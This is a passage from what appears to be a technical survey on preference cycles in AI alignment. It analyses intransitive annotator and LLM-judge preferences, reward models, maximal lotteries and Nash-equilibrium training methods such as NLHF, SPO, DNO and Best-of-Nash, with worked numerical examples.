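Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that it shows even that. Each student faced each pair 20 times, and Tversky looked for cycles in the choices they made more than half the time. But someone whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next can produce such a cycle while being perfectly consistent on each occasion. There is a stricter test. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so however a person's rankings vary,

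P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the evidence for cycles was compatible with preferences that change but are consistent at any one time. Changing your mind about whether accuracy or clarity matters more isn't an error, so the summary people sometimes give, "most apparent cycles are noise", is a little too strong.

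The annotator with three criteria fails the test because the three probabilities are all 1 and add up to 3. The cycle example passes because its sum is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.85, so its table is not evidence that anyone is inconsistent.

### Consistent people with circular majorities

The smallest group cycle needs three equal groups of annotators with rotated rankings.

| Share of annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
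|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | A | B | C |
| 1/3 | B | C | A |
| 1/3 | C | A | B |

In an example of the Condorcet paradox, two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The report's cycle example can arise in the same way, for instance if 30% of annotators rank the answers A > B > C, 30% B > C > A, 25% C > A > B, and 15% A > C > B.

How often should we expect this? Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. They take m annotators, at least three, each with a strict ranking of n answers. In the simplest version, every annotator independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Then

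P(the majorities contain a cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. With three annotators and three answers, the probability is only 12 in 216, or 5.6%, but it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n increases.

It is unrealistic to assume that all rankings of real answers are equally likely, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, which gives each answer a positive weight. An annotator fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next answer from those left with probability proportional to its weight. The same kind of bound holds if all the weights stay between two fixed limits, however many answers there are.

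### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns majorities within a panel of m annotators, and m stays fixed while n grows. This matters a great deal. Under the Luce model, the chance that a random annotator prefers answer i to answer j is

weight(i) / (weight(i) + weight(j))

which is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. The whole population therefore has no cycle at all, and a reward model could represent its preferences perfectly. The cycles come from asking only a few people. As n grows, the answers crowd together between the fixed limits, many pairs become close to a coin toss, and a small panel gets some of them the wrong way round. If n stays fixed and the weights differ, adding annotators makes the cycles disappear.

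Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences. Their proof supports this for the majority votes of a small panel, but not for the population the panel is drawn from, because Bradley-Terry fits their own model of that population. The rotated groups are a better argument for the conclusion, since that cycle remains however many people vote, but the theorem gives no reason to think that real annotators divide that way.

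Majority cycles are impossible under other assumptions, as Duncan Black proved in 1948. If answers differ only in length, for example, and each annotator prefers whichever is closer to their ideal length, an odd number of annotators never produces a majority cycle, however many answers there are. Real answers differ in more than one respect, so cycles are possible. How often they occur depends on how annotators' rankings are distributed, which has to be measured.

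### Some cycle, or no winner

A cycle among some of the answers doesn't always stop a developer from choosing one. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers. The first three form a cycle, with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but the fourth is a Condorcet winner because it beats each of them, with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. The cycle matters only for methods that need the full ranking, such as training on ranks.

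With three answers and no ties, a cycle occurs exactly when there is no winner, meaning no answer that beats both of the others. With more answers, the lack of a winner still guarantees a cycle, but a cycle can also occur among answers that all lose to a winner. Every possible choice leaves a majority that would have preferred another answer only when there is no winner, and in that case equilibrium methods return a mixture of answers.

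The theorem has a counterpart for this more serious case. Under the Luce model with bounded weights, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists also falls to zero, but much more slowly, at about the rate

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three annotators this is 1/√n, so four times as many answers roughly halve the chance of a winner once n is large. For five annotators the rate is n^(−2/3). The result still holds if some annotators have arbitrary rankings, provided that more than half follow the Luce model.

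These results are limits, and developers usually compare between four and a few dozen answers. Suppose one answer has 50 times the weight of each rival, so an annotator prefers it to any given rival 98% of the time. A majority of a three-person panel then prefers the rival in about 0.11% of comparisons. Among 16 answers, the stronger answer beats all 15 rivals by majority at least 98% of the time. The probability of a winner would still go to zero as the number of answers grew without limit.

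### Random error in model judges

Model judges are easier to study than people because they will compare every pair in a set. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of prompts in RewardBench 2 on which a judge's verdicts contained at least one cycle. Each prompt in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, has one good answer and three worse ones. For five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3, the share ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. About 92% of the comparisons produced a winner, and the rest were ties.

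The judge's instructions made a large difference. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the cycle rate was between 5.7% and 6.7% under three sets of instructions and 2.3% under a fourth. Cautious instructions lead to more ties, and a tie can't be part of a cycle. The instructions that produced the fewest cycles also gave the lowest accuracy, 76.8%, compared with 82.0% to 85.7% for the others.

Liu and colleagues attribute the cycles mainly to random error. We can check how much error that would take. If each verdict is independently wrong with probability e, three answers form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). Writing x for that quantity, four answers contain a cycle with probability

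3x − 2x²

Without ties, cycle rates of 5.0% and 8.2% correspond to error rates of only 1.7% and 2.9%. Under the most accurate instructions, Qwen3-32B was wrong in 14.3% of comparisons between the good answer and a worse one. If it made independent mistakes at that rate on every pair, about 34% of prompts would have a cycle, but the actual figure was 6.7%. Ties explain part of the difference, but most of the judge's mistakes probably form a consistent, wrong order. A low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is right.

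The cycle rate also depends heavily on the number of answers, so any report of it should include the group size. At those error rates of 1.7% and 2.9%, a group of eight answers would contain a cycle about 30% and 45% of the time, respectively.

### What removing the cycles gains

The same paper proposes Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), which removes cycles before training. It deletes contradictory verdicts with the same shortcut as PGED, then sets each answer's reward to its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts. If a prompt has no cycle, TCR deletes nothing, so the reward is equivalent to an ordinary win rate.

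Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 real user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and ran each method five times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model scored 52.9 when trained with TCR, 51.6 with plain win rates and 48.4 with separate marks for each answer, with standard deviations of about 1 point. With Qwen3-8B and a different training algorithm, TCR led win rates by 0.6 points.

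The gain is small and shouldn't be relied on. TCR scores 52.9 in one of the paper's comparisons and 51.8 in another, apparently with the same setting. HodgeRank, which fits scores to the verdicts by least squares, scored 52.5 without deleting anything. When every pair has a verdict, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so after GRPO rescales them they should give nearly the same training signal as win rates. The two still ended up 0.9 points apart, which makes a lead of 1.3 points weak evidence of an improvement.

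The experiments also don't establish that the cycles were errors. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers, 85% of the deleted verdicts were wrong, but random error was the only source of cycles there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TCR may delete valid preferences when a cycle is genuine. Repeating the comparisons would help distinguish genuine cycles from those caused by random error, which should become rarer as verdicts accumulate.

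### Bias in model judges

Repeating a comparison doesn't remove a judge's bias. If a judge always picks the answer it reads first, and a developer shows it A before B, B before C, and C before A, it will return the same cycle every time. Showing each pair in both orders turns the cycle into three ties. A bias causes cycles only if the advantage it gives an answer changes from pair to pair. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, because length puts the answers in a single order.

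Inconsistent judges also affect the ranking of whole models. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that the preferences of judges on AlpacaEval were not transitive and that the ranking depended on which model served as the baseline. Comparing every model with every other gave a more reliable ranking.

### Judges with more than one ordering

In both the random-error and bias explanations, the judge has one underlying ranking that something disturbs. A model might instead contain several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time, so that its answers resemble those of a group of annotators. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven open models, which repeatedly compared 50 items of each of four kinds: jokes, people in the path of a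 runaway car, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. Every pair appeared under four wordings and in both orders, with random labels.

The first tests checked whether one order plus noise could explain the choices. Under that assumption, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of the two margins. In nearly all the tests, the models broke this rule more often than noise would allow, even when the wording and presentation order stayed fixed. But choices can break the rule without forming a majority cycle, as in the split example, where everyone prefers B to C but A beats C by only 60 to 40. The tests are therefore evidence against a single ordering, but they don't measure how often cycles occur.

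Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and chance of a random choice. To keep the extra parameters from giving the mixture an unfair advantage, they hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single ordering in most combinations of model and task. The gains were largest for the runaway car and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

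What the extra orderings mean depends on the task. Human choices about the runaway car also split into several orderings. One, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives, which look like real differences in values. On city populations, two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings put Denver third among the 50 cities while its dominant ordering put it 41st, a persistent confusion about one city. Deleting a contradictory verdict might be right for Denver and wrong for the runaway car, and the pattern of verdicts alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

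As Chawla and colleagues point out, the fit can't fully distinguish several orderings from errors correlated across comparisons. The items also weren't AI answers, so a judge of chatbot replies may behave differently. Still, the result weakens the assumption behind TCR. If a judge draws on several orderings, its majority verdicts can form a cycle that repeating the comparisons won't remove.

### General preference models and their cyclic data

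A model can represent cycles without processing two answers together. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each answer a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each vector is a two-dimensional arrow of length 1, and the log-odds that one answer beats another is the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. Three arrows 120 degrees apart form a cycle, in which each answer beats the next with probability σ(0.87) = 0.70. Longer vectors and more dimensions allow stronger preferences and more complicated patterns. The model processes each answer only once, so the number of model runs grows with the number of answers rather than the number of pairs.

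To test it, Zhang and colleagues built preference cycles from UltraFeedback, where each answer has separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers that form a cycle when the criterion changes between comparisons. For example, A is more honest than B, B is more helpful than C, and C is more honest than A. They labelled each pair by the criterion used to compare it, then removed the criterion's name. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances.

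Zhang and colleagues' model predicted 100% of the choices on all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50.0% to 62.9%. Any set of scores must get at least one of the three comparisons in a three-answer cycle wrong, so the Bradley-Terry model could predict at most 66.7%. It came close to that limit on three of the datasets, although Zhang and colleagues compare its result to guessing.

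The test shows that such a model can represent cycles. It doesn't measure how often they occur, because no annotator expressed these cycles and the dataset kept only sets of answers that formed them. On RewardBench, which has ordinary preference pairs, the new model beat Bradley-Terry by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter base model but only 1.3 with an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains could come from the greater flexibility of vectors, even if the data contain no cycles. After three rounds of training, policies trained with the new model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval than those trained with Bradley-Terry, but they also gave longer answers, and their length-controlled win rates were lower in all four settings.

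### Measuring cycles among human annotators

None of this measures how often people's preferences among AI answers form cycles. Ordinary preference datasets can't be used to measure it either, because they typically contain only one comparison per pair, and a cycle requires at least three comparisons within one set of answers.

A suitable study would sample perhaps four answers to each prompt from one model, without selecting for disagreement, and have the same annotators judge all six pairs. The annotators would need to be able to declare a tie, and to judge the pairs again later in shuffled order with the positions swapped. These repeats would help separate the sources of cycles.

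| Source | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| One person's criteria | An annotator repeats the same cycle, whatever the order of presentation |
| Division within a group | Annotators are consistent, but the majorities still form a cycle as the group grows |
| Random error | The cycle fades as the same annotator repeats the comparisons |
| Bias from presentation | The cycle changes or disappears when the positions or wording change |

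Close majorities would take many annotators to establish. With 100 annotators per pair, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 60–40 majority but not a 52–48 one. Detecting a 52–48 majority equally well would take about 2,500 annotators per pair.

Full rankings are a cheaper partial substitute. Researchers could count circular majorities directly in the Habermas Machine data, which comes from groups of five. However, rankings can't reveal cycles within one person's preferences, because ranking forces each person to be consistent. Majorities among only five people also partly reflect who happened to be in the group. Either kind of study should count prompts with any cycle separately from prompts where no answer beats all the others.

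## Policies that no alternative beats on average

When no answer beats all the others, a developer can sample from several answers instead of always giving the same one. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average. It doesn't require scoring the answers, and at least one exists for every set of preference probabilities, even when the preferences contain cycles.

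### The game behind the lottery

Imagine two players who each submit an answer to the same prompt without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the majority margin,

M(A, B) = P(A over B) − P(B over A)

and the second player loses the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, submitting A against B earns 0.4. A player can also draw an answer at random, and the payoff is then the average margin over the draws.

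A maximal lottery is a distribution over answers whose average margin against every answer is at least 0. It can't lose on average to a mixture of answers either, because its margin against a mixture is an average of its margins against the answers in that mixture.

Such a distribution always exists because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Every finite zero-sum game has a value v such that one player can guarantee at least v and the other can hold that player to at most v. In this game both players have the same options, and swapping the players reverses the sign of every margin. So v equals −v, which means v is 0, and each player has a distribution that guarantees 0 or better. When both players use such a distribution, neither can gain by changing alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

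Germain Kreweras described the rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. It later entered machine learning through dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Researchers who study that problem call the lottery a von Neumann winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that several methods for training language models, including Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), approximate it.

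### Solving the two examples

In the cycle example, the margins are 0.4 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three answers in the lottery. Its margin has to be at least 0 against each of them:

against A: 0.1c − 0.4b ≥ 0

against B: 0.4a − 0.2c ≥ 0

against C: 0.2b − 0.1a ≥ 0

These conditions require c ≥ 4b ≥ 2a ≥ c, so c, 4b and 2a must be equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the only solution is a = 2/7, b = 1/7 and c = 4/7.

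C gets the largest share even though its one victory is the narrowest. Only C beats A, and its margin over A is a quarter of A's margin over B, so the lottery must choose C four times as often as B to break even against an opponent who always submits A.

The fitted reward model ranks A first. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy wins against each answer, counting a tie as half a win.

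| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always A | 50 | 70 | 45 |
| Equal thirds | 45 | 53 | 52 |

Always returning A loses to C, while the lottery ties with every opponent, winning 50% of the time. Against an opponent who picks one of the three answers at random, always returning A wins 55% of the time. A developer who chooses the lottery therefore gives up 5 percentage points against this opponent to gain 5 against C.

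If a judge reports only the majority's choice, all three margins are the same size, so the lottery picks each output with probability one third. Under the real preference probabilities, its worst-case win rate is then 45%, no better than always returning A. The lottery's protection therefore depends on estimating the margins well, which requires more than one label per pair.

In the split example, A beats both other answers by 60 to 40, so the lottery gives A all the probability. A lottery that gave any probability to another answer would lose on average to an opponent who always submits A. The same argument shows that a Condorcet winner always receives all the probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same preference pattern in an example with five people and three colours. They report that in controlled experiments with language models, their methods followed the majority and handled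 cycles better than standard RLHF did, and were less affected by extra answers, such as C, that can change a reward model's choice between A and B. These tests check that training can reproduce known properties of the rule on simple choices, but they don't establish that users would prefer the resulting model in ordinary conversation.

The lottery can also respond more gradually than a reward model when the population changes. Munos and colleagues describe three types of annotator, each with a preference in only one of the three possible comparisons and indifferent in the other two. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the lottery gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, while answer 1 gets the highest Bradley-Terry score. If the first type grows to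 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, the lottery's probabilities move to 32%, 32% and 36%, but the reward model's top answer switches from 1 to 2. The lottery changes gradually here because the majority preferences form a cycle. With only two answers, it would also switch abruptly, because it gives all the probability to whichever answer 51% of the population prefers.

### Nash learning from human feedback

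A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to list the margins and solve the inequalities. NLHF instead trains a preference model, which reads two answers together and estimates P(A over B), and then trains a policy to do well in the game. As in ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy. The opponent pays the same penalty, so the training policy maximises, and the opponent minimises,

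P(policy over opponent) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy) + β · KL(opponent ‖ reference policy)

At the equilibrium the two are identical, and each answer's probability is proportional to

reference probability × e^(win rate against the policy itself / β)

IPO's solution has the same form, except that its win rates come from a fixed opponent. In NLHF, the opponent changes with the policy until the two match. The developer therefore no longer chooses the comparison pool, a choice that determined the winner for a fitted reward model. The reference policy still affects the result through the penalty.

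Solving this equation for the cycle example, with all three answers equally likely under the reference policy, gives the following probabilities in percent.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO against the reference policy, β = 0.1 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| NLHF, β = 0.1 | 44 | 21 | 35 |
| NLHF, β = 0.01 | 33 | 13 | 54 |
| Maximal lottery | 29 | 14 | 57 |

With β = 0.1, NLHF still favours A, as the reward model does. It approaches the lottery only when the KL penalty is very small. Its difference from IPO also grows as the penalty shrinks, since IPO with β = 0.01 puts more than 99% of the probability on A. A developer who trains with a strong KL penalty may therefore get a policy that behaves little like the lottery, even when the preferences contain a cycle.

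Finding the equilibrium by training is difficult because the outputs that beat the policy change as the policy changes. A policy that mostly returns A improves by shifting to C, then to B, then back to A, so it can circle the equilibrium without settling. For many standard algorithms, only the average of all the policies produced during training converges, and a developer would have to store those policies to use the average.

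Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by training against a geometric mixture of the current policy and the initial one. The mixture raises each answer's probability under each policy to a fixed power, multiplies the two results and rescales the products to sum to one. The current policy's reward is the preference model's estimate of its chance of beating an answer from this mixture. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy then converges to the regularised equilibrium, so old copies needn't be kept. The proof assumes a separate adjustable probability for every answer to every prompt, which a neural network doesn't have. Sampling exactly from a geometric mixture of two language models is also hard, so the practical version approximates it. A variant, Nash-EMA, uses a running average of past parameters as the opponent.

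Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on summaries of Reddit posts and called the approach promising. They used the language model PaLM 2 Large to compare the trained models with each other and with an RLHF baseline. The task is now mainly of historical interest. Beating an RLHF baseline overall would also not show that cycles mattered, because a pairwise preference model can be more accurate than a reward model even when the preferences contain no cycles.

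### One policy playing against itself

The game has two players, but a developer needs to train only one. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), by Swamy, Dann and colleagues, introduces Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which samples several answers from the current policy and has a judge compare them. Each answer's reward is the share of the other samples that it beats, which is a Borda score with the policy's own output as the comparison pool. The round-robin baseline in Tournament-GRPO assigns rewards the same way.

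One player is enough because two copies that start out identical and use the same learning rule will remain identical. The game is symmetric, so each copy would gain the same amount by moving towards a given answer, and both therefore make the same update.

Self-play finds the lottery when the policy's learning rule has low regret, meaning that no fixed alternative would have scored much more in total against the same opponents. The policy faces itself in every round, so its expected total margin after T rounds is 0. Let R be the most that any fixed alternative could have scored in total against those opponents. Since the opponents were the policy's own earlier versions, no alternative beats the average of these versions by a margin greater than R/T. For a no-regret algorithm, R grows more slowly than T, so this bound shrinks towards 0.

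The guarantee applies to the average of the policies, not to the last one. Swamy and colleagues point out that a developer could in principle combine the policies into one by mixing their output probabilities, but averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't do that.

The experimenters tested SPO on simulated control tasks with four kinds of preference. When comparisons followed a single reward, SPO learned from fewer samples than methods that repeatedly fit a reward model. When the experimenters randomly flipped some of the comparisons, the two approaches performed about equally well, although SPO didn't need a reward model. In another task, the goal was to earn as much reward as possible over the first three-quarters of a movement without crossing a reward threshold in the last quarter. SPO could learn this too, even though the preference can't be expressed as a sum of rewards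 for individual moments.

The last task combined subpopulations whose preferences formed a cycle. SPO consistently found the equilibrium mixture, while the reward-model method always settled on one fixed behaviour. This is good evidence that SPO does what the theory predicts when there is a cycle. Programs supplied the preferences and the experimenters built in the cycle, so the test doesn't measure how often a language model would benefit from SPO.

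### Direct Nash Optimization and its replication

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a method from Rosset and colleagues, adapts self-play to the DPO loss. In theory, each round works out every answer's win rate against the current policy, then multiplies the answer's probability by

e^(win rate/η)

and rescales, where η sets the size of the step. Training reaches this target by matching DPO's implicit reward to the win rates. Repeating the step is a form of self-play, so the average of the resulting policies approaches the maximal lottery.

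The version that developers can run is different. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from the published description. For each prompt, they sampled five answers from the current policy and added one from GPT-4o. GPT-4o then read all six together and scored each from 0 to 6. They usually kept pairs in which the better answer scored at least 5 and led by at least 2 points, and trained on them with the ordinary DPO loss. They repeated the process three times on new prompts and mixed in some pairs from earlier rounds.

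This procedure uses ratings in place of win rates. Each answer has only one rating within its group, so the procedure can't represent a preference cycle. Any improvement therefore comes from repeated training on fresh, rated answers, and isn't evidence that it helps to model cycles.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compared each model's answers with its own. The win rates are adjusted for answer length.

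| Model | Win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 2,237 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0 | 2,173 |
| DNO, one round | 39.0 | 3,281 |
| DNO, two rounds | 41.6 | 3,626 |
| DNO, three rounds | 45.3 | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4 | 1,873 |

With Mistral 7B, the win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, and the average answer became more than five times as long. All of these results come from single training runs in 2024. GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so part of the gain may reflect its bias toward answers like its own.

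Much of the benefit seems to come from GPT-4o's answers. In a separate set of runs on Llama, removing them from the candidates lowered the length-controlled win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as DPO on the fixed dataset. Removing the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the win rate by about 10 points in the closest comparison. But removing GPT-4o's answers lowered the raw win rate by less than 1 point, and the model trained with the full method wrote much longer answers, so the size of this effect depends on the length correction.

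A run with the same 2-point margin but a different training pipeline and a cap on training steps scored 37.7%, about 6 points below the comparable full run. Tsai and colleagues therefore treat differences of a few points as suggestive.

The theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over to these models. It assumes that the policy can represent each exact update and that the training data cover the answers that matter, and using a neural network ensures neither. Tsai and colleagues also evaluated one final model instead of the average over rounds. The loss doesn't match the theory either. Two win rates differ by at most 1, so the exact DNO target for a pair can't exceed σ(1) = 0.73, but the DPO loss pushes the same pair towards 1. Rosset and colleagues justify using the DPO loss by rescaling the win rates and keeping only pairs with a large gap, but a large gap on a 0-to-6 rating scale needn't be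 a large gap in win rate.

### Solving the game among sampled answers

A developer can also solve the game when a user asks a question, without training the policy. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, propose Best-of-Nash, which samples N answers, asks a preference model about every pair, and finds the lottery over the sample. The problem is a linear program, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear:

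maximise v, subject to the lottery's win rate against each sampled answer being at least v

The system then returns one answer drawn from the lottery. With 64 samples, it needs 2,016 comparisons, as many as a round robin. In the cycle example, if the samples happen to include only A and B, the system always returns A because C is missing from the game. A faster variant, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated small updates but needs the same comparisons.

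Hosseini and colleagues measure a policy's error by its duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds one half. Always returning A in the cycle example has a gap of 0.1, because C wins 55% of the time. They prove that

duality gap ≤ 3 · ε · C

when N is at least 4 · ln(2/ε) · C. Here ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the preference model's probabilities, and C, the universal coverage, measures how poorly the reference policy covers the possible answers. It is the largest average value of policy probability divided by reference probability that any policy can achieve. The policy that achieves it always returns the rarest answer, so C is 1 divided by that answer's reference probability.

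This makes the bound very weak in practice. With three equally likely answers, C is 3. If ε is 0.05, the theorem requires 45 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.45, which still allows an opponent to win 72.5% of the time. A language model has a huge number of possible answers, many of them very unlikely, so C is enormous and the bound is larger than any possible gap. Hosseini and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches up to a constant factor, so no other algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee. For methods that assume a scalar reward, the corresponding bound grows only with the square root of coverage, and it depends on how well the reference policy covers one good policy instead of every policy. Allowing cycles therefore weakens the guarantee, at least in the worst case.

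The experimental results look much better than the bound. Hosseini and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three datasets and drew 64 samples per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the outputs against a reference answer, reading each pair in both orders. The table gives win rates in percent, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Dataset | One ordinary answer | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
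|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 |

On TLDR, this was about as good as a version of the same model trained with DPO, and a preference model one-twentieth the size gave similar results. With 100 prompts, the standard error can be as large as 5 points, so the results don't show which of the two equilibrium methods is better. On HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, the gains over one ordinary answer are too large to be due to chance. But almost any competent rule for choosing among 64 answers would beat picking one at random, so this comparison supports using the preference model but doesn't show that the equilibrium calculation helps. When one of the 64 answers beats all the others, Best-of-Nash returns it, as a round robin would.

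### Whether to plan for the worst opponent

NLHF trains a policy to do well against an opponent who studies it and picks the answer most likely to beat it, but a chatbot has no such opponent. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), Koriyama and Liang argue that this makes NLHF more pessimistic than reward-based training, and that it may be the wrong goal for a generative model. In the cycle example, the lottery only breaks even against a random opponent that A would beat. The worst case matters more if a developer expects a competitor's model, or the next version of its own, to give whichever answers beat the current policy.

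Koriyama and Liang propose improving an answer step by step. Given a current answer x, their method draws the next answer y with probability proportional to

reference probability of y × e^(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) is larger when people are more likely to prefer y to x. Repeating the step creates a Markov chain, a process in which each draw depends only on the one before. Over many steps, the share of draws that go to each answer settles down, and these shares are the final policy.

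This policy is provably close to the NLHF equilibrium when preferences are close to what a single score could express. In that case, the first step of either method gives almost the same policy as RLHF with each answer's average preference as its reward, and cycles start to affect the policy at the second step. The cycle example agrees fairly well with this. If U(x, y) is (P(y over x) − 0.5)/β and β = 0.1, the chain settles at 41% A, 26% B and 33% C, while NLHF gives 44%, 21% and 35%.

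The methods' results diverge when preferences count for more. With β = 0.01, the chain almost always goes from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, so it spends about a third of its time on each. This equal mixture loses 55% of comparisons to A. In the split example, every annotator prefers B to C, but with β = 0.1 the chain returns C 12% of the time, compared with 5% for NLHF. A loses to neither B nor C, so the chain is as likely to move from A to C as from A to B, regardless of how B and C compare.

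The chain's practical advantage is that a user can keep asking for another answer. Koriyama and Liang illustrate this with three annotators whose rankings form a cycle. Drawing independently from the NLHF policy, which gives each answer one third, takes three attempts on average to reach an annotator's favourite. Always moving to the answer that most annotators prefer to the current one takes two. But showing the three answers in random order without repeats also takes two, so the gain in this example comes from avoiding repetition. They prove that following preferences can reduce the number of attempts in more general cases. Their numerical test of the chain's agreement with NLHF uses 20 simulated answers, and how the chain would work with a real language model and real users is an open question.

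### Copies and near-copies

Exact copies of an output don't distort a maximal lottery the way they distorted the reward model's ranking in the split example. If the cycle example contained three identical versions of C, they would share C's probability of 4/7, and A and B would keep theirs. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this property, called clone consistency, among the main reasons for using the rule.

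Adding a near-copy of an answer can change the lottery a great deal. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer X to Y, so the lottery always picks X. A developer then adds X′, which corrects a spelling mistake in X, and 90% of annotators prefer it to the original. The edit also changes the wording a little, and 51% prefer Y to X′. These figures are possible even if each annotator has a consistent ranking. The three answers now form a cycle. Because X′ beats X by a margin of 0.8 and the other two margins are only 0.02, the lottery gives Y a probability of 95% and the two versions of X about 2.4% each.

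A correction to X has made the system switch almost completely to Y. Agreement about the spelling mistake counts as a large margin in the lottery, although the mistake barely matters to anyone. Little is lost in terms of preference, because X and Y were nearly tied from the start. But the answers users see can change abruptly, and a language model that samples dozens of similar answers will produce many near-copies. Clone consistency for exact copies doesn't rule out these abrupt changes.

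### Judging by several criteria at once

Everything so far assumes that each pair gets one overall verdict and that a mixture's win rate is the average of its answers' win rates. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues give an example in which the second assumption fails. One driving policy is comfortable and another is fast, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one, which makes it the maximal lottery. Yet a majority prefers an equal mixture of the two to either one alone, possibly because the mixture is acceptable on both comfort and speed, while each original policy is poor on one.

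One remedy is to ask for a separate comparison on each criterion and look for a policy that does well on all of them, but the argument that guaranteed a maximal lottery then fails. Suppose everyone finds one policy more comfortable and another faster. If a learner mixes them equally, an opponent who knows this can choose the comfortable policy and hold the learner to a 25% win rate on comfort. No other mixture does better on its worst criterion. If the opponent has to commit first, the learner can copy it and win 50% of comparisons on both criteria. The order of play therefore changes the result, which the minimax theorem rules out when there is only one criterion.

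Bhatia and colleagues therefore have the developer specify a target set of acceptable results, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on every criterion. A Blackwell winner is the policy whose worst result, over all opponents, comes closest to this set. In the example, no policy can guarantee 40% on both criteria, and the equal mixture comes closest, falling 15 points short. In their user study of autonomous driving, the Blackwell winner did better on people's overall preferences than the von Neumann winner. But choosing the target set is a value judgement, because it determines how much comfort a developer may trade for speed.

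For language models, *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version in which a KL penalty keeps the opponent near the reference policy. Without the penalty, an opponent who could choose both the criterion and the answer might make every policy look bad. The paper's algorithm, PROSPER, looks for a policy that does as well as possible on its worst criterion for each prompt. The penalty also removes the need to train a second model, because a formula gives the opponent's best reply, which is the reference policy reweighted towards answers that beat the learner. PROSPER then finds the criterion on which the learner does worst and updates the policy by least squares.

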